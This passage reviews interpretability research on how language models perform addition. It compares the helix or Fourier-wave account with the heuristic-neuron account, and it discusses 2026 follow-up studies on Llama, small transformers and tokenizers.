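Together, the two paths can give an exact answer without a separate carry. For 36 + 59, suppose the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, and the second gives a last digit of 5. Any ten consecutive numbers contain exactly one that ends in 5, so the answer is 95. The estimate has to be accurate enough to exclude 85 and 105, but it doesn't have to distinguish 95 from 94 or 96.

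The helix can provide both kinds of information, since the line and the circle of 100 indicate approximate size and the circle of 10 indicates the last digit. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar division of labor in models trained further on arithmetic. MLPs mainly used slow waves to approximate the size of the answer, while attention layers mainly used fast waves to determine properties such as whether the answer was even or odd.

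### Whether the accounts conflict

The studies disagree most clearly about whether the models use an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that they use neither a robust algorithm nor memorization, while Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that they use a form of the Clock. Part of this disagreement may come from the method of classifying neurons.

Matching a neuron's strongest activations to a rule can't show that the neuron isn't part of a rotation algorithm. Suppose a neuron's activation is a cosine wave that repeats every five numbers and peaks at numbers such as 2, 7 and 12. The 20% of numbers that activate it most are exactly those that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, so the classification would count it as a perfect match for a remainder rule. Similarly, a very slow wave would look like a rule for a range of numbers.

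Nikankin and colleagues accept that the models use waves but consider them only part of the mechanism, with many heuristics built on top. The two accounts are compatible if waves represent the numbers and neurons respond to particular combinations of them. The Haiku result fits either account, because estimating size is a range rule and finding the last digit is a remainder rule.

The accounts may also apply to different models. The helix evidence is strongest for GPT-J, which got only 23% of additions with numbers up to 300 right when Nikankin and colleagues tested it. Their main evidence comes from Llama3-8B, which is closely related to the model where the helix account works least well. Their study also covers multiplication and division, and adding angles gives no obvious method for either.

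A more direct test would be to replace Llama's important neurons with fitted waves, as McCracken and colleagues did for modular addition, and measure accuracy. If accuracy held, the heuristics would mostly be a description of the waves, whereas a drop would mean that the neurons contain something the waves leave out.

### Later evidence

Work from 2026 brings the accounts closer together but doesn't extend them to much newer models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) returns to Llama-3.1-8B and identifies 28 MLP neurons in layer 18 that use waves to compute the sum of two numbers. Nikankin and colleagues kept many more neurons in Llama3-8B, 200 per layer, but their circuit had to produce the final answer as well as compute the sum.

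The study also finds that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition for concepts that wrap around. To find the month five months after October, for instance, it would add 10 and 5 to get 15, then convert 15 to March. A circle of 12 would give the answer directly, as the circle of 113 does in modular addition, but reusing addition saves learning a separate circuit for each cycle. The researchers had to multiply their changes to the features for the sum by 10 to steer the model toward other answers. They take this as a sign that these features alone may not fully override what later layers compute.

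*Assign and Add* (2026) reports similar reuse in a small transformer trained on modular addition. Some problems gave the numbers directly, and others gave variables that stood for them. Attention fetched the values, and the same later circuit added them in both cases. This circuit also developed waves.

Finding waves in a model doesn't prove that it uses them for addition. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) describes other recent work that found similar geometry for months and years in word2vec, a much simpler method that represents words based on the words that appear near them. That work attributes the geometry to patterns in which words occur together. The experiments that remove or replace the waves are therefore stronger evidence that a model uses them than their presence alone.

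*Convergent Evolution* also trained models on addition from scratch and found that the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, determines whether waves appear. When each number was a single token, several strategies worked, and the representation a model learned depended on the optimizer. Nikankin and colleagues had warned that their conclusions might not hold for models that read one digit at a time.
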